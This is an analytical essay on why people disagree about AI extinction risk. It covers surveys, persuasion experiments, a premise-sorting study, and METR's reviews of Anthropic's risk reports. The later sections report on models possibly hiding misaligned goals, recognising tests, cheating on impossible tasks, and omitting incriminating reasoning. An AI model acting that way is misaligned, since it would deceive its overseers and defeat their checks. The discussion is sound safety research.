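Self-selection is especially likely in Field's sample because he recruited safety researchers through a safety fellowship. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27. Given these averages, being a safety researcher has a correlation of about −0.4 with agreeing. It seems plausible that it also has a correlation of a little over 0.5 with knowing what instrumental convergence is. If so, the ten or so safety researchers could produce the whole −0.23 correlation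 between familiarity and agreeing, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

A much larger sample shows a similar pattern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the full results of the survey in which AI researchers gave a median 5% risk of extinction or disempowerment. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it, which is a difference in odds of about 1.9 times. Asked about the overall effect of human-level AI, those who had thought more gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome (15% against 10%), but both groups gave 5% to an extremely bad one. Thinking more about AI was therefore associated with both greater hopes and greater fears, and self-selection could explain both.

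To separate learning from self-selection, researchers have to choose what each person reads. In the second half of his survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *Wired* news article about preventing the misuse of AI, didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant, and the four texts had similar effects.

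This counts a little against Field's own explanation, since supplying some of the missing information made almost no difference. However, only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, and each text took less than five minutes to read, so the survey could have detected only a large effect. Some written comments also look like real disagreement. One respondent understood the argument but thought it was a bad one, complaining about people who "extrapolate naively from a graph" and arguing that the same logic would predict impossibly small transistors.

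Longer conversations may have more effect. In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented arguments about alignment and about why an AI might resist being shut off. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The follow-up period was much longer than in any of the experiments below, but the researchers were judging from memory how their own beliefs had changed, and a "lasting effect" could mean anything from a new worry to a clearer reason for not worrying.

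### An audience at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured beliefs immediately before and after an hour of argument at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

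Kestin and Soares used the large survey's question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended the event, and 89 answered both before and after it. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, using the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range.

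| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Mean change in percentage points | Likelihood ratio for that change, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 | 1.63 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 | 1.50 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 | 1.13 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 | 0.85 |

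(The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all, who raised their estimate.)

The last column is a rough conversion into the likelihood ratios used so far. Kestin and Soares report a different kind of likelihood ratio, which compares the observed mix of rises and falls with what we would expect if everyone who moved were equally likely to go up or down. Nine of the people who had heard a little went up and none went down, so their ratio is 2⁹, or 512 to 1. For the whole audience it is 3,734 to 1. These ratios are good evidence that people tended to move up, but they don't measure how far.

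On average, people didn't move very far. Even the newcomers shifted only as much as if they had seen evidence with a ratio of about 1.6, while a ratio of 208 still separated the two groups' medians at the end of the 2023 collaboration. People had only an hour and may move further if they keep reading, but hearing the basic case once closes only a small part of a gap that large.

The less people had heard beforehand, the more they changed their estimates, as an information gap would predict. But before the event, estimates had no significant correlation with how much people had heard, and afterwards those who had heard less gave higher estimates. If the groups started level, the newcomers finished about 16 points above the self-described experts. So within this audience, the event seems to have created a disagreement between newcomers and people who already knew the arguments.

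One possible reason is that newcomers heard the full case for worry but only some of the replies, while experts already knew many more. Another is that the experts had already taken Soares's arguments into account. We can't infer much about experts from ten self-described ones. Eight of them did not change their answers, and Kestin and Soares say the evidence that experts as a group moved down is weak.

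There are other reasons for caution. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and its starting median was 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just learned how much there was to know might have rated their earlier knowledge lower. Forty people answered only the first survey, and we don't know whether they left because they were unconvinced. The study had no control group and no later survey, and the main speaker was also one of the study's authors.

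### Experiments with the public

Larger experiments with control groups have found modest effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introductory text, presenting AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The control group saw none. On a five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 and no longer statistically significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested.

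Because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, we can be fairly confident that the headlines caused the change. But a headline contains hardly any argument. Participants mostly learned that other people were alarmed, which is some evidence of danger but does not explain why an AI might seek power.

Merely reading a forecast seems to change minds even less. ScienceBlog reports an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults either no forecast or a forecast that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Most people's views on when automation would affect them, and on what the government should do, hardly changed.

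Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and found little effect. To check that reading could change views at all, they also gave 100 Americans excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI, and kept the 97 who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

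These readers came away with a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions about AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't, and about 37 times more probable for safety testing. Like Kestin and Soares's ratios, these measure how sure we can be that opinions changed, not how much they changed. The results were inconclusive for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is a little surprising because loss of control is central to the case for existential catastrophe. Hou and colleagues asked different questions on that subject before and after, which may have hidden a change. Or the articles may have made people feel worse about AI in general without convincing them that humans might lose control of it.

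### Learning, persuasion and politeness

In *Views on AI Existential Risk*, Kestin and Soares treat the audience's growing confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. Those who raised their estimates also tended to become more sure of them, and newcomers gained the most confidence. Learning would have this effect, but so would skilled persuasion, and the two would look much the same in a survey taken ten minutes later.

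How far people move also depends on who is speaking. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive, mainly because they could supply a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. A listener who moves further because a speaker supplied more facts may well have learned more, but could also have heard more facts selected to favor one side. In that case, an equally skilled opponent of Soares might have moved the Harvard newcomers down.

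Politeness is another explanation, since people who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researchers hope for. AI Impacts, the group that runs the large survey of AI researchers, tried arguments for AI risk on members of the American public in an informal poll, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The poll included a dummy argument, introduced like the others, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of eleven, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk. They seem to have given credit to anything the researchers called an argument, so their risk estimates are probably a better guide than their ratings to what persuaded them.

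In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate after reading an argument, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. Much of the movement came from people entering their answers on a slider, where it is hard to hit the same point twice. The least effective argument was that experts give a substantial probability of extinction, such as 5%. That result may be sensible, because the median participant had started at 11%, so an expert estimate of 5% was a reason to go down.

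*Just the Facts* describes controls that would help separate these explanations.

*Just the Facts* (2026) studies chatbots that try to talk people out of conspiracy theories. One group discusses an unrelated topic with the chatbot, such as cats and dogs, to measure how much people's answers drift when nobody argues against them. Another group learns in advance that the chatbot will try to change their minds, to test whether the effect depends on the chatbot seeming neutral. *Just the Facts* also warns that people may concede that the reasons they gave were wrong but still hold the belief. Similarly, someone might accept that a dangerous AI would be hard to switch off but still think that nobody will build one.

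If people changed their minds because they understood a new argument, much of the change should also remain months later, even after they have talked to friends who disagree. A second survey of the Harvard audience could have tested this cheaply.

### What balanced material adds

An early round of the AI Impacts poll listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When the organisers removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. The early round was small and the organisers did not assign people to the two versions at random, but the reversal suggests that one-sided material affects estimates partly because it leaves out the counterarguments.

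At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three percentage points against it. The audience had chosen to come, and a change this small is compatible with the debate having had almost no effect.

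Deliberative polling is a more careful version of the same idea. In the process *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes, organisers poll a random sample of citizens and give them vetted, balanced reading. Participants discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the poll again. This can bring politically opposed participants closer together on complicated policy questions. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes one such poll, with a control group, on whether governments should use AI to help with decisions about parole, welfare-to-work programmes and where to place refugees. Participants became more supportive of using AI after learning about the specific cases. Learning more about AI can therefore make people more or less worried about it, depending on what they learn.

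Balanced material makes it harder to guess which answer the researchers want, and lets people see whether an argument holds up against a reply. But someone has to decide what counts as balance. If organisers give equal space to a strong argument and a weak one, readers may assume the two are equally good. The side that gets the last word may also have an unfair advantage. A reader of the AI Impacts results suggested adding a response to each counterargument, but admitted that this might just reverse the effect again. Organisers could randomise the order, let each side choose its own best material and give both sides the same number of replies.

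The organisers would have to find suitable participants soon. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Many of them have probably met the claim without the reasoning behind it, so before their first poll the organisers would need to test how well people know the arguments, rather than rely on whether they have heard that AI might be dangerous.

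## Sorting disputes by the kind of premise that divides people

A probability doesn't show which of a person's reasons the other side rejects. Carlsmith's six premises showed this for one argument, but his reviewers had to answer in his terms. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), who study organisations, instead examined what people had said about AI in their own words. *Why They Disagree* uses interviews with researchers, executives and writers from Lex Fridman's podcast, which usually last two or three hours. The first version appeared in December 2025. The main results below come from the revised version of September 2026, which covers more conclusions.

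### Five kinds of premise

Truong and colleagues treat an opinion as a conclusion that rests on a chain of premises, and they sort the premises into five types. The argument of one guest, Roman Yampolskiy, contains all five:

- A definition gives the meaning of a term. Yampolskiy uses "existential risk" to mean that humanity is destroyed.
- A current fact is something the speaker presents as already true, without giving a reason. He says that today's AI systems behave in ways their developers did not intend.
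- A forecast is a claim about what will happen, again without a reason. He expects superintelligent systems to be unpredictable.
- A causal belief is about what leads to what. He thinks that the harm a system can do grows with its abilities.
- A value is a judgement that something is good or bad, such as that human extinction would be bad.

Language models do most of the sorting. In the first version, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 divided each transcript into passages on a single theme. Two other models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separately summarised what the guest had said about AI, and GPT-4.1 compared their summaries with the transcript and wrote a final one. The three models divided the work in the same way to extract the chains of premises. They also added premises that the argument needed but the speaker had left out. For example, Yampolskiy never said that extinction would be bad, so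 the models added that premise and marked it as implicit.

Two people independently checked 200 of the chains. Neither found invented content, and both passed 196 of the chains without reservations. This is good evidence that the models can summarise an argument faithfully, but the reviewers did not check the later steps, in which the models decided where two arguments conflict and why.

Those steps depend on a distinction between derivative disagreements, which follow from an earlier disagreement, and root disagreements, which do not. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI might kill everyone. According to the models, that disagreement derives from an earlier one about whether the story of an AI escaping human control makes sense. Andreessen thinks the story contradicts itself, while Yudkowsky describes step by step how it could happen.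 If Andreessen came to find the story coherent, his forecast might change too, whereas arguing about the forecast directly would probably achieve little.

### What divides people about extinction

The revised study contains 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 are optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones in 9,182 pairs and found a real contradiction in 82% of them. In the rest, the two speakers were discussing different things or held compatible views.

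The table gives each type's average share of the root disagreements, for extinction and for two other subjects. The first column of figures gives each type's share of all premises in the contradictory pairs about extinction. If every premise were equally likely to start a disagreement, the first two columns would match.

| Type of premise | Share of premises, extinction | Root disagreements, extinction | Root disagreements, jobs | Root disagreements, AI companionship |
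|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current fact | 39% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Causal belief | 29% | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Definition | 5% | 4% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Value | 17% | 11% | 7% | 30% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements about extinction concern causal beliefs or forecasts. Fewer than a fifth concern current facts, even though current facts are the most common kind of premise.

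These figures are less precise than the thousands of pairs suggest, because each conclusion appears in many pairs, so one unusual argument can affect about a hundred comparisons. Truong and colleagues allow for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions instead of the pairs. Causal beliefs are still over-represented among the roots, by between 6 and 17 percentage points.

The first version describes most of the causal disputes as a conflict between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something engineers design and can therefore control, while pessimists tend to see it as developing properties nobody planned. The two groups of forecasters in 2023 had a similar difference in worldview.

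However, the optimists do not share one model of AI. The revised version lists 38 separate arguments on their side, 16 of which come from a single conclusion. Some guests see no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Others expect superintelligence but think that it will lack the drive for power that evolution gave humans, that it will be wise enough to care about ethics, or that rival AI systems will keep one another in check. Refuting any one of these arguments would not change the minds of most of the optimists.

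### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The computer scientist Yann LeCun told Fridman that a sudden, uncontrollable superintelligence that wipes out humanity is implausible. His argument has 12 premises in the first version of the study. He expects progress to be gradual because AI still needs better memory, reasoning and planning. He thinks intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that developers can control an AI's behavior through its design. He also expects society to improve the guardrails on AI step by step, just as engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements.

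Yampolskiy used a chain of 31 premises to conclude that superintelligent AI poses overwhelming and probably catastrophic risks that nobody can adequately control. He argued that developers do not directly design modern AI, because it emerges from a training process they poorly understand. He also argued that no test can prove that a system isn't deceiving its makers, and that a single failure with a superintelligence could be fatal for humanity.

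The models traced the whole dispute to one disagreement. LeCun claims that design can control AI behaviour, while Yampolskiy claims that controlling a superintelligence is fundamentally impossible. The models classified this as a disagreement about current facts because neither premise, as they recorded it, includes a reason. But no superintelligence exists to examine, so neither man could settle the matter by showing the other a fact. The two men seem to disagree about how AI works, which is much closer to a difference between their own models of AI.

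The dispute arguably has a second root. LeCun mentioned jet engines, and the language models supplied the unstated premise that AI safety will develop as safety did in other complex technologies. A pessimist would attack this premise, because engineers could learn from an engine that failed, but on Yampolskiy's view nobody may be left to learn from the first failure of a superintelligence. Even if LeCun convinced him that control was possible in principle, they could still disagree about whether people would get enough attempts to achieve it. The revised version suits such a dispute better because it allows a pair to have several roots.

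Values play no visible part in these disagreements. All five of Yampolskiy's value premises came from the language models, and hardly anyone would dispute them. One is that extreme and possibly unending suffering is bad.

### AI companionship

When the guests discuss AI and human relationships, values and definitions account for 40% of the root disagreements, compared with 15% for extinction. Causal beliefs are still the largest single type in the discussions of relationships.

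Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot company Replika, said that 80% of conversations with its chatbot make users feel better immediately. In a separate interview, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman worried about AI personas on dating platforms because he values real human interaction. He could accept Kuyda's figure and still think that people lose something important when a machine replaces a friend or partner, so more data on users' moods would probably not lead the two to agree.

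The contrast with extinction is less certain than the percentages make it seem. Only about a quarter of the opposed pairs on companionship contradict each other, and the results come from 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions. People also bring up values more often when discussing companionship, and after accounting for that, Truong and colleagues can't tell whether values are more likely than other premises to start a disagreement.

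### Information gaps and interpretive gaps

The five types don't correspond neatly to the two kinds of gap. A disagreement about current facts looks like an information gap, since one person may be able to show the other a document or a test result. A disagreement about causes is mostly an interpretive gap, because causal beliefs are the models people use to decide what evidence means.

Forecasts are harder to sort because, by definition, the speaker gives no reason for them. A forecast may come from a prior, a model or evidence that never came up. In the first version, Truong and colleagues note that forecasts about extinction almost always rest on unstated causal beliefs or definitions. A forecast at the root of a dispute may therefore only show where a speaker stopped explaining.

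Disagreements about definitions and values fit neither category. Two people who mean different things by "catastrophe" are answering different questions. People with different values may want different policies even if they assign extinction the same probability. Values affect a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe only when they affect what that person counts as a catastrophe, as they did for the superforecasters who doubted that a permanent loss of human power would be one.

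By the table's figures, information gaps account for about 19% of the root disagreements about extinction and interpretive gaps for 40% to 66%, depending on which category the forecasts belong to, but there are good reasons not to take these figures at face value.

The share of disputes labelled "current fact" is too high as a measure of information gaps. It includes LeCun and Yampolskiy's dispute about control, and one of the two roots of Andreessen and Yudkowsky's disagreement, which is whether arguments for existential risk can be tested at all. Truong and colleagues themselves say that Andreessen and Yudkowsky partly disagree about what kind of claim is admissible as evidence. Some disputes labelled causal, meanwhile, could exist because one person lacks evidence. An engineer may believe that training produces unplanned behaviour because she has watched it happen, and someone who disagrees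 with her might change their mind after seeing the same results.

### What a podcast leaves out

The transcripts record only what people chose to tell an interviewer. Yampolskiy mentioned that users can trick current AI systems into ignoring their safeguards. LeCun's chain doesn't include this, but he presumably knows it and doesn't think it matters much. The transcript of an optimist who didn't know it would look the same. Two guests may also state the same facts even though one has read a hundred papers that the other has not, so agreement on the stated facts is weak evidence that two people are equally well informed.

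The guests also mostly weren't talking to each other, so they had no chance to answer their opponents' best points. Some spoke years apart. In one opposed pair, the chip designer Jim Keller was interviewed in early 2020 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in 2025. Hassabis could draw on five more years of AI progress, including everything since ChatGPT. Any disagreement caused by those extra years would be an information gap, however the models classified it.

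Speakers left much of their reasoning unstated. In the first version, 96% of the chains contain at least one premise that the language models supplied. About half of the causal premises and more than 90% of the value premises are implicit. The models fill these gaps with premises that would make the argument work, on the assumption that the speaker is coherent, but the speaker's real reason may have been different. This method can also easily miss unusual values, because it tends to attribute to speakers the conventional judgement that extinction is bad. At least one guest seems not to hold that judgement in its usual form, having argued that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a disease, because AI might go on to do something interesting.

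*Decoding cultural conflicts* (Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, 2023) describes an experiment in which 95 Americans read a short argument between two managers about opening a nursery at work. Those who read a version about consequences, such as less absenteeism or more legal liability, rated differing beliefs about cause and effect 4.1 out of 5 as the source of the dispute, and differing values 2.2. Those who read a version about fairness and moral duty rated differing values 3.5 but still gave cause and effect 3.3, so they partly mistook a dispute about values for one about consequences. Truong and colleagues report that language models also attribute too many disputes to causal beliefs, which is the largest category in their own results.

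The three models also often disagreed with one another. For extinction, the two models that worked independently had both found the conflict in 74% of the final disagreements, and both matched the final decision about whether it was a root in 73%. When they had found the same conflict, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. These figures could overstate the method's reliability, because models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

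The study's first version used 1,072 contradictory pairs about extinction and put causal beliefs at 37% of the roots, forecasts at 27% and current facts at 19%, all close to the later figures. But definitions fell from 17% to 4% between the versions, and values rose from 1% to 11%. The revision changed both the material and the method, so the cause isn't clear. The finding that most roots are causal beliefs or forecasts seems fairly robust, but the claim that people hardly disagree about values seems much less so.

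The study also contains no probabilities. Eight guests count as optimists because they think the danger comes from people misusing AI rather than from AI acting on its own, though some of them may expect terrible misuse.

### Belief and Plausibility

Transcripts also don't show how much people think they know. A sceptic may give a low probability because she has strong evidence that AI will be safe, or because she has seen little evidence either way and assumes that disasters are rare. Lohn (2026) proposes a way to tell these cases apart in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

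Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief. The four sides that aren't known to be blank could all have stars, so the probability is at most 4/6, which Lohn calls the Plausibility. If you had to give a single probability, you might assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones and say 1/3. Belief and Plausibility differ by 3/6 because you have not seen three of the six sides. If you saw those three sides, Belief and Plausibility would be equal.

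For AI risk, an expert would divide 100% into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I):

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

Lohn converts these figures to a probability by leaving out ignorance and dividing C by C + N. The table applies his method to 0.1% and 25%, the starting estimates of the two groups in the 2023 collaboration. The people in the table are invented, and Lohn gives the figures for all of them except the first.

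| | Certain of catastrophe (Belief) | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident sceptic | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Unsure sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Unsure concerned person | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |
| Confident concerned person | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

The two sceptics give the same probability of catastrophe, but one thinks it is almost ruled out and the other thinks it is quite plausible. The two people in the middle rows have the same Belief in catastrophe, although their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They disagree only about how strong the case against a catastrophe is and how much remains unknown.

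Lohn's conversion leaves out another possibility that matters here. By dividing C by C + N, he assumes that whatever an expert doesn't know will resemble what they do know. Someone could fill in the unknown part with a prior instead:

probability = Belief + ignorance × prior for the unknown part

In the die example, a person who thinks each hidden side has a 50% chance of having a star would say 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2, or 42%, instead of 1/3. The unsure sceptic has a Belief of 0.05% and ignorance of 50%. A prior of 0.1% for the unknown part gives a probability of 0.1%, while a prior of 50% gives 25%. Two people could therefore agree about the strength of the evidence and about how much they don't know, and still differ as much as the sceptics and the concerned group do.

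### What the extra numbers would add and cost

Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. In a study that gave everyone the same evidence, organisers could ask both questions before and after people read it. The ratings could then help to separate different priors from different models, as likelihood ratios would. Lohn reports that Rosenberg and colleagues now also favour giving more weight to alternatives of this kind.

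The answers would measure perceived ignorance, though, which can be quite different from an information gap. Someone who has never come across an important argument may report very little ignorance because they don't know they are missing it. The die example also makes the task look easier than it is, since a die has six known sides but nobody knows how much there is to learn about AI. One person's "50% ignorant" may therefore mean something different from another's. And if concerned participants count a theoretical argument as evidence and sceptics don't, the new numbers will reflect their old disagreement.

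Combining several people's answers requires further choices. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remainder of each expert's answer represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If it instead represents confidence that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule puts both figures at 4.2%, while Yager's rule, which treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. None of these calculations suits people who have all read the same packet, because their evidence isn't independent. For them, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average.

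Lohn accepts that such varied results are a serious shortcoming, and that people have had far more practice with probabilities. Accuracy would also be difficult to reward, because a forecaster who reported a Belief of 0% and a Plausibility of 100% for every question could never be wrong. A tournament would still need the ordinary probability to score anyone.

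## When one side has seen evidence the other has not

In the studies and debates so far, people argued mostly from public material. But an AI company knows things about its models that outsiders don't, such as how it trained them, how they did in unpublished tests and what its staff have seen them do. Outsiders may therefore disagree with a company about risk only because they lack its evidence.

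Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR, whose test results supplied the best shared crux in the 2023 collaboration, read unpublished versions of its reports on catastrophic risk and publish reviews of them. The reports cover whether the company's present models could cause a catastrophe, which is a narrower question than whether AI will cause one by 2100. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Evan Hubinger, who has put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, co-wrote the company's internal review of that report. So someone can know a company's internal evidence well and still be very worried about later models.

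### Anthropic's claim and METR's answer

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic rates the risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe in high-stakes settings as "low". The company had rated this risk "very low" in February, and thought its evidence could still plausibly support that rating.

The argument has eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. The third is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not discovered is "very unlikely". According to two others, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some models were misaligned.

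Anthropic supports the third claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic says each argument alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Two readers could accept all four and still disagree about how unlikely hidden misalignment is overall, because the arguments add up to "very unlikely" only if no single mistake could undermine several of them.

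Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's answer in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review only on Anthropic's internal version, which contains examples that the public version omits, and they describe the review as "relatively lightweight".

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

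Two of Carlsmith's reviewers also reached the same 2% estimate for different reasons. The reasons matter because models keep improving. Someone who feels safe because a model can't do much will worry more when its successor can do more, while someone who trusts the alignment training may not. Anthropic and METR could therefore agree about the models of July 2026 and disagree about those of 2027, even if neither had learned anything new about alignment.

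### What the withheld examples changed

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR saw examples that were withheld from the public, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The extra information didn't change their answer to the main question, presumably because that answer didn't rely much on safeguards.

Their criticism of the case against misalignment looks more like a difference in interpretation. Anthropic's staff and the reviewers read the same report, and the staff drew much more assurance from it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether a more powerful AI would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or only taught it to do well on the tests, so the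 same score can reassure one reader much more than another.

But the two sides still didn't have equal evidence after METR had read the internal report. Anthropic's staff work with these models every day and know a great deal that no report contains. Some of their greater confidence may come from that knowledge, which reviewers who saw only the report couldn't share. So the remaining disagreement may come partly from unequal information that the review was too limited to correct, and not entirely from different interpretations of the evidence.

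### A review that marked what access changed

An earlier review shows the effect of access in much more detail. In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's reviewers report asking more than two dozen questions, and their *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks the objections that Anthropic's private answers removed or weakened. In the review, an objection is "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about part of the argument, and "minor" if it is very unlikely to affect the conclusion.

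| What METR learned privately | Effect on its judgement |
|---|---|
| Results of further checks on whether training tasks reward power-seeking | Reduced a significant objection to a minor one |
| Why Opus 4.6 refuses to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models | Dropped a minor objection |
| When the model cheats on impossible tasks, it generally reasons about doing so | Dropped a minor objection |
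| The model's score on a test of rare, deliberate failures was low | Dropped a minor objection |
| How far its scale and training differed from those of its predecessor, Opus 4.5 | Took less reassurance from the predecessor's good behaviour |
| A test of the model's ability to carry out a hidden task had flaws, and its real ability was probably lower than reported | Worried slightly less about that ability, but slightly more about errors in Anthropic's other experiments |

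The first four rows show small information gaps that were resolved in Anthropic's favour. Someone who had read only the public report could reasonably have raised the same objections and could not have known that Anthropic had answers. The last two rows show why outsiders can't assume that whatever a company withholds is reassuring. In the last row, a single fact lowered both METR's estimate of a danger and its trust in the source.

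Other disagreements remained after the private answers. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, mainly because none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought this would be possible within three months. METR pointed out that three of them had first answered that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic had published the first answers, so METR needed no special access to find them. METR gave the final count less weight because the follow-up might have pressured employees to change their answers. Even this disagreement partly involved missing information, since METR said it couldn't judge the size of the effect without knowing how Anthropic had conducted the follow-up.

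The two also interpreted the alignment tests differently. Anthropic thought that generating new scenarios for each run largely solved the problem of models recognising they were being tested. METR expected models to recognise the scenarios as artificial anyway, and wanted to know how this affected their behaviour. Partly for this reason, METR recorded its view as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

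METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It reported that the redacted material had not greatly influenced its conclusions. Public evidence that people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident did affect its confidence.

Public evidence had an even larger effect in another review, published that May. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. This is the closest any of the reviews comes to a before-and-after comparison, although METR described what it would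 have thought and had not recorded an estimate at the time.

The August report partly lacked this kind of evidence. Anthropic's most capable model on 15 July, which the report calls Model 2, was used only inside the company. The public couldn't try it or see whether anything had gone wrong, so anyone judging its risk relied more on what Anthropic chose to show them.

### What a company doesn't know about itself

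METR's questions have also exposed an error by Anthropic itself. In reviewing the 2025 report, METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions on which its judgement would rest. One concerned how much Anthropic's training had pushed the models to change the reasoning they write out before they answer. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes this exchange and still lists a significant objection that rests partly on this pressure.

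A single question improved both sides' information, so outsiders can add to what the company knows as well as learn from it. A reader who is handed a finished document can't have this effect, which is one drawback of the October 2026 review compared with the two earlier ones.

The 2025 review also shows how much an outside reviewer has to take on trust. Anthropic gave METR estimates of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4. METR considered these estimates important to its conclusions but couldn't verify them directly. To check the company's answers, it planned to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was substantially consistent with the company's.

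### Three reviewers and no starting estimate

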